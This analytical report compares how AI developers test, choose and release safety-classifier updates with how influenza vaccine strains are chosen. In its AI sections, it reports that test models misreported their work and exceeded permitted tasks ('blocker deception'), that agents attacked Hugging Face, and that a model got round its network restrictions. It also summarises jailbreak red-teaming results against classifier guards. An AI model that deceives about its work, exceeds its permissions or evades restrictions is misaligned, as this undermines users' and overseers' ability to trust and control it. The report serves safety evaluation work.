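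The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also sets out who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, company leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. If a model reaches High capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. At the Critical level, this requirement also applies during development. Other developers have made similar commitments, though their policies differ in detail. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development, timetables for testing before and after deployment, and internal and external oversight.

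Outsiders mostly have to infer the rest of how developers decide what to ship. The word "sufficiently" doesn't set a threshold, and a list of tests doesn't show which result would have stopped a release or how many extra false alarms a developer would accept for a stronger guard. Sangfor's release rule is unusually explicit because it sets a minimum score of 95 on each new threat.

### Four versions of Anthropic's guard

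Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published an unusually full comparison of candidate guards. The first version, which was tested in Anthropic's public challenge in 2025, uses one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer. Attackers had learned to split a harmful exchange between the prompt and the answer so that neither looked bad by itself. The second version therefore uses a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The third saves money by having a cheap classifier screen all traffic and pass about 10% to a better one. In the fourth, the production version, a probe screens all traffic at almost no cost and passes about 5.5% to a classifier. The final decision combines both scores.

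Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one technique got answers to at least six of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Live traffic flagged |
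|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production version has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate depends on a single discovery in about 1,700 hours of testing. Testers found six vulnerabilities in the two-stage and production versions together. If the two versions were equally strong, and each vulnerability was equally likely to turn up on any attempt, the production version would have had at most one of the six about half the time (calculated here from the counts). If it were only as strong as the last generation, it would still have done this well about 15% of the time. The evidence is firmer for the three newer versions combined. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000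 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation, and luck alone would produce an improvement this large only 4% or 5% of the time. Reading both sides of the exchange therefore probably helps, but the data don't show which of the three newer versions is strongest.

The four versions were also tested guarding three different chat models, though the researchers think this mattered little. For the last two versions, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. Those changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the newer versions may be somewhat better than their rates suggest.

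The time taken to find a vulnerability is harder to interpret. The only vulnerability found in the production version took 30 hours, which the researchers describe as the highest minimum discovery time of any version. But the shortest of five or thirteen searches will usually be shorter than a single search, even if all the guards are equally strong. The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage version took 33 hours on average, slightly longer than the one in the production version. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for either version. This doesn't prove much about the production version, because expert testers outside the programme did find one for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

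The versions in the table differ most clearly in how much computation they use. The production version needs less than a twenty-eighth as much as the last generation and about an eighth as much as the two-stage version. Cunningham and colleagues call the production version the best trade-off, but they give no formula for weighing computation against the other measures. It's reasonable to infer that computation decided the choice between the newer versions, since the evidence on robustness wasn't enough to choose between them.

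### Flags on live traffic

The paper compares the production version's flag rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes this as an 87% drop. Assuming ten million exchanges a day, the difference of 0.33 percentage points amounts to 33,000 exchanges a day.

That comparison isn't like for like, though. When the researchers rebuilt the last-generation design for this study, it flagged only 0.073% of live traffic. The production version flags 2,300 fewer exchanges a day than this rebuilt system, rather than 33,000 fewer, and 1,400 more than the two-stage version. The 0.38 figure was also imprecise, since it was within the original study's margin of error.

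Anthropic measured the production version's rate by shadow deployment, which means running a candidate on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. Throughout December 2025, the new guard ran on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This method gives a realistic flag rate and running cost, and the candidate's mistakes can't affect users. If the developer also records the old guard's decisions on the same exchanges, it can have people review only those where the two guards disagree.

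A flag rate includes harmful requests the guard was right to flag, so it isn't quite an over-refusal rate, although Anthropic's summary describes it as one. The two will be close if nearly all flagged traffic is harmless. Shadow deployment is also nearly useless for measuring how well a guard stops adaptive attackers, because they never see the candidate's decisions and so have no reason to change what they do.

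### Which results a benchmark could have supplied

Cunningham and colleagues used a benchmark to measure how often known attacks succeed. It contained about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, all from testers whose work was never used to train the classifiers. On these exchanges, a probe combined with a small classifier did better than either alone and better than two classifiers combined. The production version uses this combination, and it also had the lowest vulnerability rate when people attacked it. In this case the benchmark results agreed with the results of human attacks, although the evidence from those attacks was weak.

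A benchmark could also have given a rough estimate of the flag rate. The researchers set the thresholds of the first two versions so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On live traffic, one flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%, a nearly twofold difference that a developer relying on WildChat would not have expected. Some of that difference may come from the traffic itself, since the versions didn't all run over the same period.

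A two-stage guard uses more computing when its first stage passes more traffic to the second. To estimate how much it will use, a developer needs to test it on a realistic mix of conversations. On a benchmark made up of attacks, the first stage would pass on nearly everything, so the developer would greatly overestimate the computing the guard needs in real use.

A fixed benchmark could not have measured how quickly people find new vulnerabilities. Drawing on their experience of deployment, Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases. They also found that bugs in the software around the classifier can act as jailbreaks. Testing the classifier alone would miss these bugs.

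### The best score flatters the winner

Choosing the candidate with the best benchmark score makes that score misleading, even if the benchmark is perfectly fair. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates that are equally good, each with a true attack success rate of 5%, and tests each on 200 prompts. By luck, some candidates will score above 5% and some below. The standard error of each score is

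√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 1.54 percentage points

The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The standard deviation here also happens to be 1.54 percentage points, so the winning guard should score about 5 − 1.54 × 1.54 ≈ 2.6%. An exact calculation with whole numbers of prompts gives 2.8%. The developer appears to have nearly halved the attack success rate, even though the guards are identical.

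Real candidates differ in their true rates, so choosing the one with the best score still helps, but less than it appears to. If the true rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner of ten will score about 2.2% on average and have a true rate of about 4.2%. The developer would therefore think it had gained 2.8 points when it had gained about 0.8.

One remedy is to pick the winning update on one set of prompts, then test it and the current guard on a second set that had no part in the choice. Luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second, so the new score is unbiased for attacks of that kind. With only 200 prompts, though, a score of 5% will still be uncertain by about 3 points either way.

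Larger samples also reduce the error. With 2,000 prompts per candidate instead of 200, the winner of the ten equal guards would score about 4.3%. To keep the average exaggeration below half a percentage point, the developer would need about 4,500 prompts per candidate.

The third remedy is to limit how often the developer reuses a set of prompts. If the developer tries 100 equally good candidates on the same 200 prompts over a year, the best will score about 1.6%. A confirmation set becomes less reliable in the same way, because once the developer has used it to reject a few candidates, it is part of the selection. A developer can replace the set after a fixed number of uses, or give it to a separate team that reports only whether a candidate passed.

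Cunningham and colleagues' benchmark is mildly affected by this bias. For each pair of classifiers, they chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set itself. This probably did little harm, since they were choosing a single number using thousands of exchanges and found that equal weights worked nearly as well for the winning pair.

### A rule for choosing

Suppose a developer has corrected its scores and must choose between two candidates. A simple rule, made up here for illustration, is to ship the one with the lower expected cost over the next month:

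expected cost = a × r + w × u + f + g × d

- a is the harm that attacks from known families would do if the guard stopped none of them, and r is their success rate against the candidate.
- w is the same total for unknown families, and u is a cautious estimate of their success rate. The developer could take u from the upper end of the results of held-out family tests, because families that appear later will probably be harder to stop.
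- f is the cost of wrongly blocked requests.
- g is the daily cost of keeping the current guard in place, and d is the number of days until the candidate is ready.

Suppose a wrongly blocked request counts as 1 unit of loss and a successful attack as 100. If attackers make 10,000 attempts a month with known attack families, then a, the monthly loss if every attempt succeeded, is 1,000,000. Candidate A is excellent on known attacks and ready now. Candidate B is weaker on known attacks and needs five more days, each adding 1,000 units of loss, but it does better on held-out families.

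| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Known families | 1% success: 10,000 | 3% success: 30,000 |
| Wrongly blocked requests | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Delay | 0 | 5,000 |
| Subtotal | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Cautious success rate, unknown families | 60% | 30% |
| Total if w = 50,000 | 60,000 | 75,000 |
| Total if w = 200,000 | 150,000 | 120,000 |

A is the better choice with the lower weight on unknown families, and B is better with the higher weight. They tie at w = 100,000, which at 100 units per success means 1,000 attempts a month from unknown families. To choose between them, the developer only has to judge whether to expect more or fewer than 1,000 such attempts a month, perhaps from how often new families have appeared and how quickly they spread.

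A looks three times as good as B on a benchmark of known attacks, but the benchmark does not measure w. The score can also distort the rule if the developer does not allow for the luck in the winner's score. Using 2.8% for a candidate whose true rate is 5% would understate its cost by 22,000 units a month, which is most of the gap between A and B before unknown families are counted.

Adding everything up works poorly for catastrophic misuse. If one successful attempt could kill thousands of people, its assumed harm will dominate the total, and the choice will depend on a number nobody can estimate well. A developer could instead first rule out any update that fails a fixed standard for the worst kinds of harm, then apply the formula to the rest.

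### Releases that tests stopped or changed

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of pre-release tests stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but found more deceptive behaviour in its own tests than in the previous model, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within scope and telling users about its work.

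GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but had to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The tests measured the model's own conduct, not its resistance to jailbreaks. The case shows that a bad laboratory result can stop a release, but not that the model would have behaved the same way in real use, since the public never used it.

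OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The successor didn't pass every test cleanly either. According to OpenAI's own summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the name "blocker deception". Jailbreak resistance had also got worse, so OpenAI adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests before release.

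OpenAI evidently doesn't require a new version to do at least as well as the old one on every test. It held back one model partly because of how that model described its work to users, then released another that had become worse in a related way. The second problem may have been much smaller, or improvements elsewhere may have outweighed it. The adjustment for jailbreaks is also ambiguous, since it may have increased over-refusal.

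Tests and incidents have delayed training as well as releases. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and restarted one large run on 28 August, once stricter requirements were in place. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports a further halt of 11 days after a different research model got round its network restrictions on 20 September.

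Outsiders may soon learn more about how OpenAI weighs such results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### Staged release and rollback

A developer can also release an update to a few users first. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company gave it to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November and planned to extend access over the following weeks to everyone approved for the same programme. It opened the older, lower-rated GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in the programme that day.

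A staged release is good at finding faults that affect ordinary users. If 1% of ten million daily exchanges go to the new version, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 exchanges has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance of appearing within three days. However, a first stage without incidents among vetted customers is weak evidence that the new version resists jailbreaks, because the developer chose those customers for being unlikely to attack. Selecting accounts at random would include some attackers, though perhaps too few to compare two good guards.

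If something goes wrong, the developer can roll back to the previous version. This is ordinary practice in software, and developers presumably do it with guards too. It's easier if they keep the old version running and decide in advance what would trigger the switch, such as the flag rate doubling within an hour.

Rolling back a safety defence carries a risk that rolling back most software doesn't, because it reopens the gap that the update closed. Suppose a new guard blocks a jailbreak that is spreading but also blocks thousands of chemistry students. Going back to the old guard would help both the students and the attackers. The developer may do better to keep the new guard and raise its blocking threshold for ordinary accounts. OpenAI can already vary strictness in a similar way, because it trained Astra so that it can apply a more conservative refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially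 high risk.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. For a guard, the main claim might be that someone without expert training can't use the product to make a biological weapon. The evidence might include human testing, held-out family tests, the over-refusal rate, and how quickly the developer can fix a newly discovered jailbreak.

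Developers are starting to use safety cases more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's approach. IT之家 reports that OpenAI requires safety cases with stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this will slow releases. These safety cases are about how the model itself behaves, but the same method could support a decision about a guard.

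However, the argument applies to only one version of the system. If a developer replaces the guard, nobody has spent 1,700 hours attacking the new one. It is still true that nobody found a universal jailbreak in that time, but that result is about the old guard. Changes to other parts of the system can also make the result out of date. A new chat model may write answers that the guard screens less accurately, and a new tool may give attackers another way in.

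OpenAI's rules already partly account for this problem. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase risk, and must consider updating them at least every six months. Six months is a long time for a guard that changes every few weeks. At Sangfor's pace of 15 new threats in two months, with one update per threat, repeating 1,700 hours of human testing for each update would take about 26,000 hours, or a year's work for thirteen people.

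Sorting the evidence by what an update could change is more practical. Regression test results stop being valid with every new version, but a developer can repeat those tests overnight. Evidence about response times stays valid after most updates. Human testing is expensive, so a developer might carry an old result over when only the threshold has become stricter, but repeat the tests when the design or the training data has changed a lot. A developer who carries a result over is assuming that it still holds, and should state that assumption in the case, since a few new training examples can sometimes weaken a guard in unexpected ways.

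In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a company may have a complete safety case that nobody in charge understands, because staff are under time pressure and AI systems can now write plausible documents. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also want each case to list its simplifications and show that they are "true enough" for the decision. A benchmark score is one such simplification. It may be true enough for choosing between guards whose scores are far apart, but not between guards whose scores are close.

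Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, neither of which involved updating a guard, and haven't yet given the proposed tests of understanding to any decision-maker. They also note that developers don't currently give customers safety cases for their models. A company that builds a product on someone else's model therefore can't easily tell whether an update has undermined the company's own safety argument.

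### Urgent fixes

A developer facing a jailbreak that is already spreading has some reason to ship a fix before collecting field evidence. Suppose the jailbreak succeeds 40 times a day, causing 4,000 units of harm a day in the units used above. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the fix is faulty and would block 50,000 harmless exchanges a day, and that the developer would notice and roll it back within a day. The expected harm from the possible fault is 5,000 units if the developer ships at once, whereas the jailbreak would cause 28,000 units of harm during a week-long wait for a full shadow deployment.

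But a shadow deployment can be shorter than a week. At ten million exchanges a day, one hour of traffic contains about 417,000 exchanges. A guard with a flag rate of 0.05% would flag about 208 of them, and the faulty version would flag about 2,080 more. Waiting the hour adds only about 170 units of harm from further successful attacks. An hour of traffic may miss problems that affect people in other time zones, so the developer should keep monitoring after release.

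Waiting wouldn't help much with the other danger, that the fix opens a new weakness. Real attackers don't react to a guard in shadow deployment, and measuring their success against a released one can take months. Developers can check faster with regression tests on old attacks and tests on held-out attack families, which they can prepare before any emergency and run in hours. Human testing can start when the fix goes live, with the old version ready to restore if testers quickly break the new one.

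If people can use the open jailbreak to get help with weapons that could kill many people, the developer shouldn't leave the gap open or rely on a hurried fix. It can block the whole topic for most accounts while it tests the fix, accepting that biologists will complain for a few days.

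## How are influenza vaccines updated on laboratory evidence?

Makers of influenza vaccines also have to release each update before anyone can know how well it works. Flu viruses change from year to year and a vaccine takes months to make, so experts choose the strains for next winter largely on laboratory evidence. But health agencies in many countries measure how well the vaccine protected people after it is released each season.

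### The yearly cycle

A flu vaccine usually contains three strains (variants of the virus), one each from the H1N1 and H3N2 groups of influenza A and one from influenza B. It mainly prompts the body to make antibodies against haemagglutinin, the surface protein that a flu virus uses to attach to cells. Mutations gradually change this protein, so antibodies against an old strain bind less well to new ones.

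Each update goes through five stages:

1. Laboratories in a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO) test 10 to 12 million samples a year and track how the viruses are changing.
2. WHO's advisers recommend strains in February for the next northern winter and in September for the next southern one.
3. Manufacturers spend about six months producing the vaccine, mostly by growing the viruses in hens' eggs.
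4. Regulators approve the new composition, and people get vaccinated.
5. Researchers estimate how well the vaccine is protecting patients, and WHO's advisers see early estimates at their next meeting.

WHO's agenda for its September meeting covers laboratory data on the viruses, flu activity around the world and tests on vaccinated people's blood (WHO, 2026). WHO announced its strains for the 2026/27 northern season on 27 February 2026, but some practical choices came later. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) was still adding suitable viruses for some types of vaccine in late May (EMA, *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition for the season 2026/2027*, 2026).

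The southern hemisphere's flu season typically runs from April to September, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*, so advisers making a recommendation in September must choose for viruses that will circulate 7 to 12 months later.

Circulating viruses can change a lot in that time. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) set the strains for the 2025/26 northern season in February 2025. Kirsebom, Thompson and colleagues (2025) then tracked H3N2 viruses in England in *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025*. None of the 91 viruses they sequenced from March to mid-May belonged to a new branch called subclade K, but 156 of the 179 from late August to October did. The advisers had chosen the vaccine strains before subclade K, the vaccine's main target, was common enough to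 appear in those samples.

### Measuring how well antibodies recognise a strain

The standard laboratory test is haemagglutination inhibition. It works because flu viruses make red blood cells clump together unless antibodies cover the viruses' haemagglutinin.

1. A laboratory infects a ferret with one strain and later takes serum, the part of the blood that contains antibodies. The ferret hasn't had flu before, so its flu antibodies come from that strain alone.
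2. Technicians dilute the serum in twofold steps, such as 1:40, 1:80 and 1:160.
3. They add a fixed amount of the virus under test to each dilution, then red blood cells.
4. They find the highest dilution at which the antibodies still prevent clumping. If this is 1:320, the titre is 320.

WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) includes results for sera against two H3N2 vaccine viruses. The table gives a selection.

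| Virus tested | Serum against the 2025/26 vaccine virus | Serum against a 2026/27 vaccine virus |
|---|---|---|
| The virus used to make the serum | 320 | 640 |
| Darwin/2100 (subclade J.2.2) | 320 | below 40 |
| Tasmania/1035 (subclade K) | below 40 | 320 |
| Nepal/S3684 (subclade K) | below 40 | 640 |
| Sri Lanka/111 (subclade K) | 40 | 1,280 |

Researchers turn these titres into an antigenic distance, a measure of how different two strains look to antibodies:

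distance = log₂(titre against the serum's own strain ÷ titre against the other strain)

Each unit of distance is a twofold drop. The distance from the old vaccine virus to Sri Lanka/111 is log₂(320/40) = 3, and the other two K viruses are further away. Laboratories generally treat a drop of up to fourfold as good recognition and a drop of eightfold or more as poor. If researchers have tested many viruses and sera, they can also draw an antigenic map, on which the distances between points fit all the measurements as closely as possible.

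The new vaccine virus is clearly a better match for subclade K, but serum against it hardly recognised the J.2.2 virus, which serum against the old vaccine virus recognised perfectly. This loss is probably smaller in people than in ferrets, since most people still have some immunity from earlier infections and vaccines. A guard classifier can similarly get worse at stopping old attacks when its developer trains it on a new one.

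Antibodies that prevent clumping may not prevent infection, so laboratories also run neutralisation tests. They mix serum with live virus, add cells that the virus can infect, and find the dilution at which the antibodies still prevent about half of the infection. In *Strain-specific differences in the response to egg-derived versus recombinant protein influenza vaccines*, Loes, Tarabi and colleagues (2026) used a faster version to test one person's serum against 58 circulating strains at once. They gave each strain its own genetic barcodes, mixed the strains, and counted the barcodes in the infected cells.

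WHO's advisers also look at antibodies from people. For the February 2026 meeting, laboratories tested 15 sets of sera from vaccinated children, adults and older adults. Antibody titres were significantly lower against many recent H3N2 viruses than against the vaccine virus, so the difference found in ferrets also appeared in people.

### What a titre of 1:40 means

Flu researchers often call people "seroprotected" if their antibody titre is at least 1:40 in the haemagglutination inhibition test. This threshold comes largely from experiments published in 1972, in which researchers exposed volunteers to flu. Volunteers with titres of roughly 1:20 to 1:40 caught it about half as often as those without measurable antibodies.

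The 1:40 threshold therefore marks about a 50% reduction in risk. If 20% of people without antibodies would get infected in an outbreak, about 10% of people with a titre of 1:40 still would. Protection keeps rising above the threshold, so counting how many people reach it can hide a large difference between vaccines. If one vaccine raises everybody to 1:40 and another raises everybody to 1:320, both score 100% for seroprotection, but the second should prevent many more infections.

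The link is also weaker outside the mostly healthy adults in whom researchers first found it. Young children seem to need higher titres. Live vaccines, which children receive as a nasal spray, can protect them without raising their blood antibodies much. The test misses other antibodies and immune cells that help fight flu. A high titre against the vaccine strain is also weak evidence of protection against a strain that has drifted from it.

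The link between antibody titres and illness is also only an individual-level association, like the one between irregular heartbeats and death, so the strain change with the best titres won't necessarily prevent the most illness.

### Approving a strain change without a new efficacy trial

In the United States and the European Union, a manufacturer can replace the strains in an approved influenza vaccine without running a new efficacy trial, because such a trial would have to follow thousands of people through a winter, and the circulating viruses would have changed by the time it ended.

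Regulators accept laboratory evidence for these updates partly because trials have already tested the type of vaccine and the manufacturer changes only the virus. The production method, dose and quality checks stay the same, so most of what the earlier trials found should still apply. If the new strain is a poor choice, the seasonal studies should reveal it, and WHO can recommend a different one for the following year. A manufacturer with a new type of flu vaccine has to provide much more clinical evidence.

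Until about 2015, European regulators also required manufacturers to run a small trial for each annual update, measuring antibodies in around a hundred people. The regulators dropped the requirement because such small trials added little useful information. Regulators can evidently do without a weak proxy test if they have a routine way to measure the real outcome.

### The test-negative design

Researchers usually measure that outcome with a test-negative study. They take patients who sought care for a respiratory illness and had a flu test, then compare how many of those with and without flu had been vaccinated. Suppose 1,000 patients have a test, with these made-up results:

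| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | 100 | 300 |
| No flu | 240 | 360 |

The odds of vaccination are 100/300 = 0.33 among patients with flu and 240/360 = 0.67 among the rest. Vaccine effectiveness is one minus the ratio of these odds:

effectiveness = 1 − (100/300) / (240/360) = 50%

Patients without flu make a good comparison group because they also felt ill and went to a doctor. If researchers compared flu patients with the general public, the result would partly reflect who tends to seek care. The method assumes that the vaccine doesn't affect the other illnesses for which people see a doctor, and that vaccinated and unvaccinated patients had similar exposure to flu. Researchers adjust for differences they can measure, such as age, region, health problems and week of testing.

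Kirsebom and colleagues also looked for an effect in the first six days after vaccination, when the vaccine can't have worked yet. An apparent benefit would have meant that healthier people were getting vaccinated. They found none. (In children the estimate was negative, probably because the tests picked up the live vaccine virus itself.)

The estimates can be imprecise. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 34% to 62%. If last year's vaccine was 40% effective, a study of this size couldn't show whether the new one was better.

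### A mismatch that did less damage than expected

In the 2025/26 season, laboratory results suggested the vaccine would do badly. Kirsebom and colleagues tested ten subclade K viruses against serum from ferrets infected with the egg-grown vaccine virus, and all ten showed a drop of more than 32-fold, or over five units of antigenic distance. The drop was at least eightfold with serum against the cell-grown vaccine virus.

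Yet early in the season, the vaccine was 72–75% effective against emergency visits and hospital admissions with influenza A in children and adolescents, and 32–39% effective in adults. These figures are similar to those for recent H3N2 seasons. Most of the patients had been vaccinated only recently, so protection might have faded later.

Larger studies mostly agreed. Lucaccioni, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance*, combined results from 19 European countries up to January. Vaccine effectiveness against influenza A for all ages ranged from 25% to 45%. For subclade K itself, the estimates were 38% and 39% in two primary care studies and 50% in a network of hospitals. But the hospital network's estimate for all H3N2 viruses was only about 21%, even though 91% of the H3N2 viruses sequenced there were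 subclade K. These figures therefore can't be very precise.

Results from China were more mixed. *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K, Beijing, China* estimated vaccine effectiveness among outpatients at 23.5% (95% interval 11.7–33.7). *Northern Hemisphere 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness* found that vaccination in Suzhou roughly halved the risk of an outpatient visit with flu. It also estimated that vaccination reduced hospital admissions by a fifth, but that result could have been due to chance.

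Several things could explain why the vaccine still worked. Ferrets in these tests have been exposed to only one strain, while most people have antibodies against several. Kirsebom and colleagues suggest that the live nasal vaccine gave children broader protection, and that England's wide use of vaccines not grown in eggs helped adults.

The ferret test would have predicted the level of protection poorly, but it may still have ranked the candidate strains correctly. A vaccine matched to subclade K might have protected adults far better than 32–39%, but this can't be checked because nobody received one that winter. Similarly, when AI developers release only the guard that scored best, they can't tell how the others would have performed in real use.

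In 2014/15 the main H3N2 viruses had also drifted from the vaccine strain, but this time the vaccine protected people less well. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that it was only 19% effective overall.

### The 2023/24 H1N1 update

An updated vaccine can also appear well matched to circulating viruses but work less well than expected. For 2023/24, WHO changed the H1N1 part of the vaccine to a strain from an emerging branch called clade 5a.2a.1. That clade later made up about 75% of sequenced H1N1 viruses in the United States and 41% worldwide. But Loes and colleagues point out that, in studies from several places, the vaccine tended to be less effective against this clade than against the other H1N1 viruses that season.

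In European primary care, vaccine effectiveness was 41% against the older clade and −11% against the new one. A negative value would mean that vaccinated people were more likely to catch the virus, but the 95% interval ran from −69% to 26%. Higher risk among vaccinated people appeared in more than one place, but it wasn't statistically significant in any of the studies that Loes and colleagues cite.

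One possible cause is that manufacturers grow the vaccine virus in eggs. Viruses often acquire mutations that help them grow there, and these can change the haemagglutinin. The egg-grown vaccine virus had lost one of the new clade's key mutations, at position 142 of the protein, and gained another change nearby. Manufacturers of recombinant vaccines produce the haemagglutinin in cultured cells without using eggs, and their version kept the mutation.

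Loes and colleagues tested blood from 38 adults in Philadelphia who received an egg-based vaccine and 37 in Hong Kong who received a recombinant one. They compared samples taken before vaccination and about four weeks after. For most strains, both vaccines raised titres two- to threefold. For strains with the mutation at position 142, the recombinant vaccine produced a significantly larger rise. The egg-based group also had lower titres against two strains that carried the mutation but were outside the new clade, which suggests that the mutation itself mattered, rather than something else about the clade.

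The comparison is confounded, however, because the two groups lived in places with different flu seasons, the Philadelphia group had lower titres before vaccination, and the recombinant vaccine contained three times as much haemagglutinin. The effectiveness studies didn't separate the types of vaccine, so Loes and colleagues can't say whether the egg mutations reduced protection in the field. Stein, Thanataveerat and colleagues (2025), in *Superior Effectiveness and Estimated Public Health Impact*, did compare types in the United States that season and reported that cell-based vaccines were more effective than egg-based ones, but the study came from a manufacturer of cell-based vaccine and covered flu in general.

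The ferret test might not have given any warning. In WHO's 2026 report, serum from ferrets infected with an egg-grown version of this vaccine strain recognised recent viruses from both clades well. Those viruses were from a later season, so this isn't a direct check on 2023/24. But it fits the idea that human antibodies, shaped by many earlier infections, can depend on a part of the virus that ferret antibodies depend on less.

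WHO's advisers sometimes know that growing vaccine viruses in eggs has caused a problem but can't avoid it. For influenza B in 2026/27, every available egg-grown virus from the new subclades had changed, so that ferret serum raised against it recognised circulating viruses less well. WHO still recommended one of these viruses for egg-based vaccines, and a different virus for other types of vaccine. It had little choice, because manufacturers still make most flu vaccine in eggs.

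An AI developer has a similar problem when it tests a guard classifier and then runs it behind different software.

### Attempts to choose better strains

Two recent projects aim to give WHO's advisers better evidence for choosing vaccine strains. One tests human antibodies against current strains much faster than before. In *Near real-time data on the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza virus*, Kikawa, Huddleston and colleagues (2025) used the barcode method to supply antibody data for the September 2025 decision. They now repeat the measurements twice a year. In the third round, Kikawa, Butler and colleagues (2026) reported 52,268 titres for 148 strains and 355 human sera collected between April and August 2026, nearly every possible combination of strain and serum. Some new mutants of subclade K and of H1N1 already escaped many people's antibodies, though the effect of some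 mutations varied a lot from person to person.

These data come from people rather than ferrets and can reveal a problem that affects only some people. They are still measurements of antibodies, not illness, and it will take several seasons to find out whether they predict vaccine effectiveness better than ferret data do.

The other project tries to forecast which viruses will be common. A review, *Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring*, describes VaxSeer, a machine-learning system that Shi and colleagues published in 2025. It ranks vaccine strains by a coverage score, which combines each circulating virus's predicted share of infections (w) with how well the vaccine is predicted to match it (m):

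coverage = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

This weighted average has the same form as the field success rate of attacks on a guard, with viruses in place of attack families. The choice of vaccine can depend on the forecast of each virus's share of infections. Suppose vaccine X matches virus A at 0.9 and virus B at 0.2, while vaccine Y matches them at 0.6 and 0.7. If A causes 70% of infections and B causes 30%, X has the higher average match, at 0.69 compared with 0.63 for Y. If each causes half, Y has the higher average, at 0.65 compared with 0.55 for X.

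Shi and colleagues tested VaxSeer on ten past seasons, using only data from before each vaccine decision. They then calculated the coverage of its strains and WHO's from the viruses that circulated and from real laboratory titres. VaxSeer's H3N2 strains had higher coverage than WHO's in nine of the ten seasons, and its H1N1 strains had at least equal coverage in six. The test shows that VaxSeer was good at picking strains with a better laboratory match, but it can't show that they would have prevented more illness, because nobody was vaccinated with them. However, Shi and colleagues found that coverage tended to be higher in seasons when the real vaccine was more effective. WHO's task is also harder, because it has to recommend viruses that manufacturers can grow.

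*VirPLM*, a later model for H3N2, was tested on the same principle. Its developers cut off the data on 1 February or 1 September, around the time of WHO's meetings, and used the following season's viruses only to judge the choices. An AI developer could likewise test how it chooses guards by rerunning past decisions with only the attacks known at the time.

### Flu vaccines and AI defences

Leng and colleagues named their jailbreak detector after immune memory, but none of the studies of AI defences discussed so far seems to compare choosing a guard to choosing flu strains. The comparison below is this report's own analysis.

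Updates to flu vaccines and AI guards both rely on proxy tests against known variants, while the real target keeps changing. But AI developers can react much faster. Sangfor can retrain its guard in 16 hours, while a vaccine strain chosen in February has to last until the following spring. Flu experts therefore depend heavily on forecasts, whereas a guard's developer depends more on noticing new attacks early.

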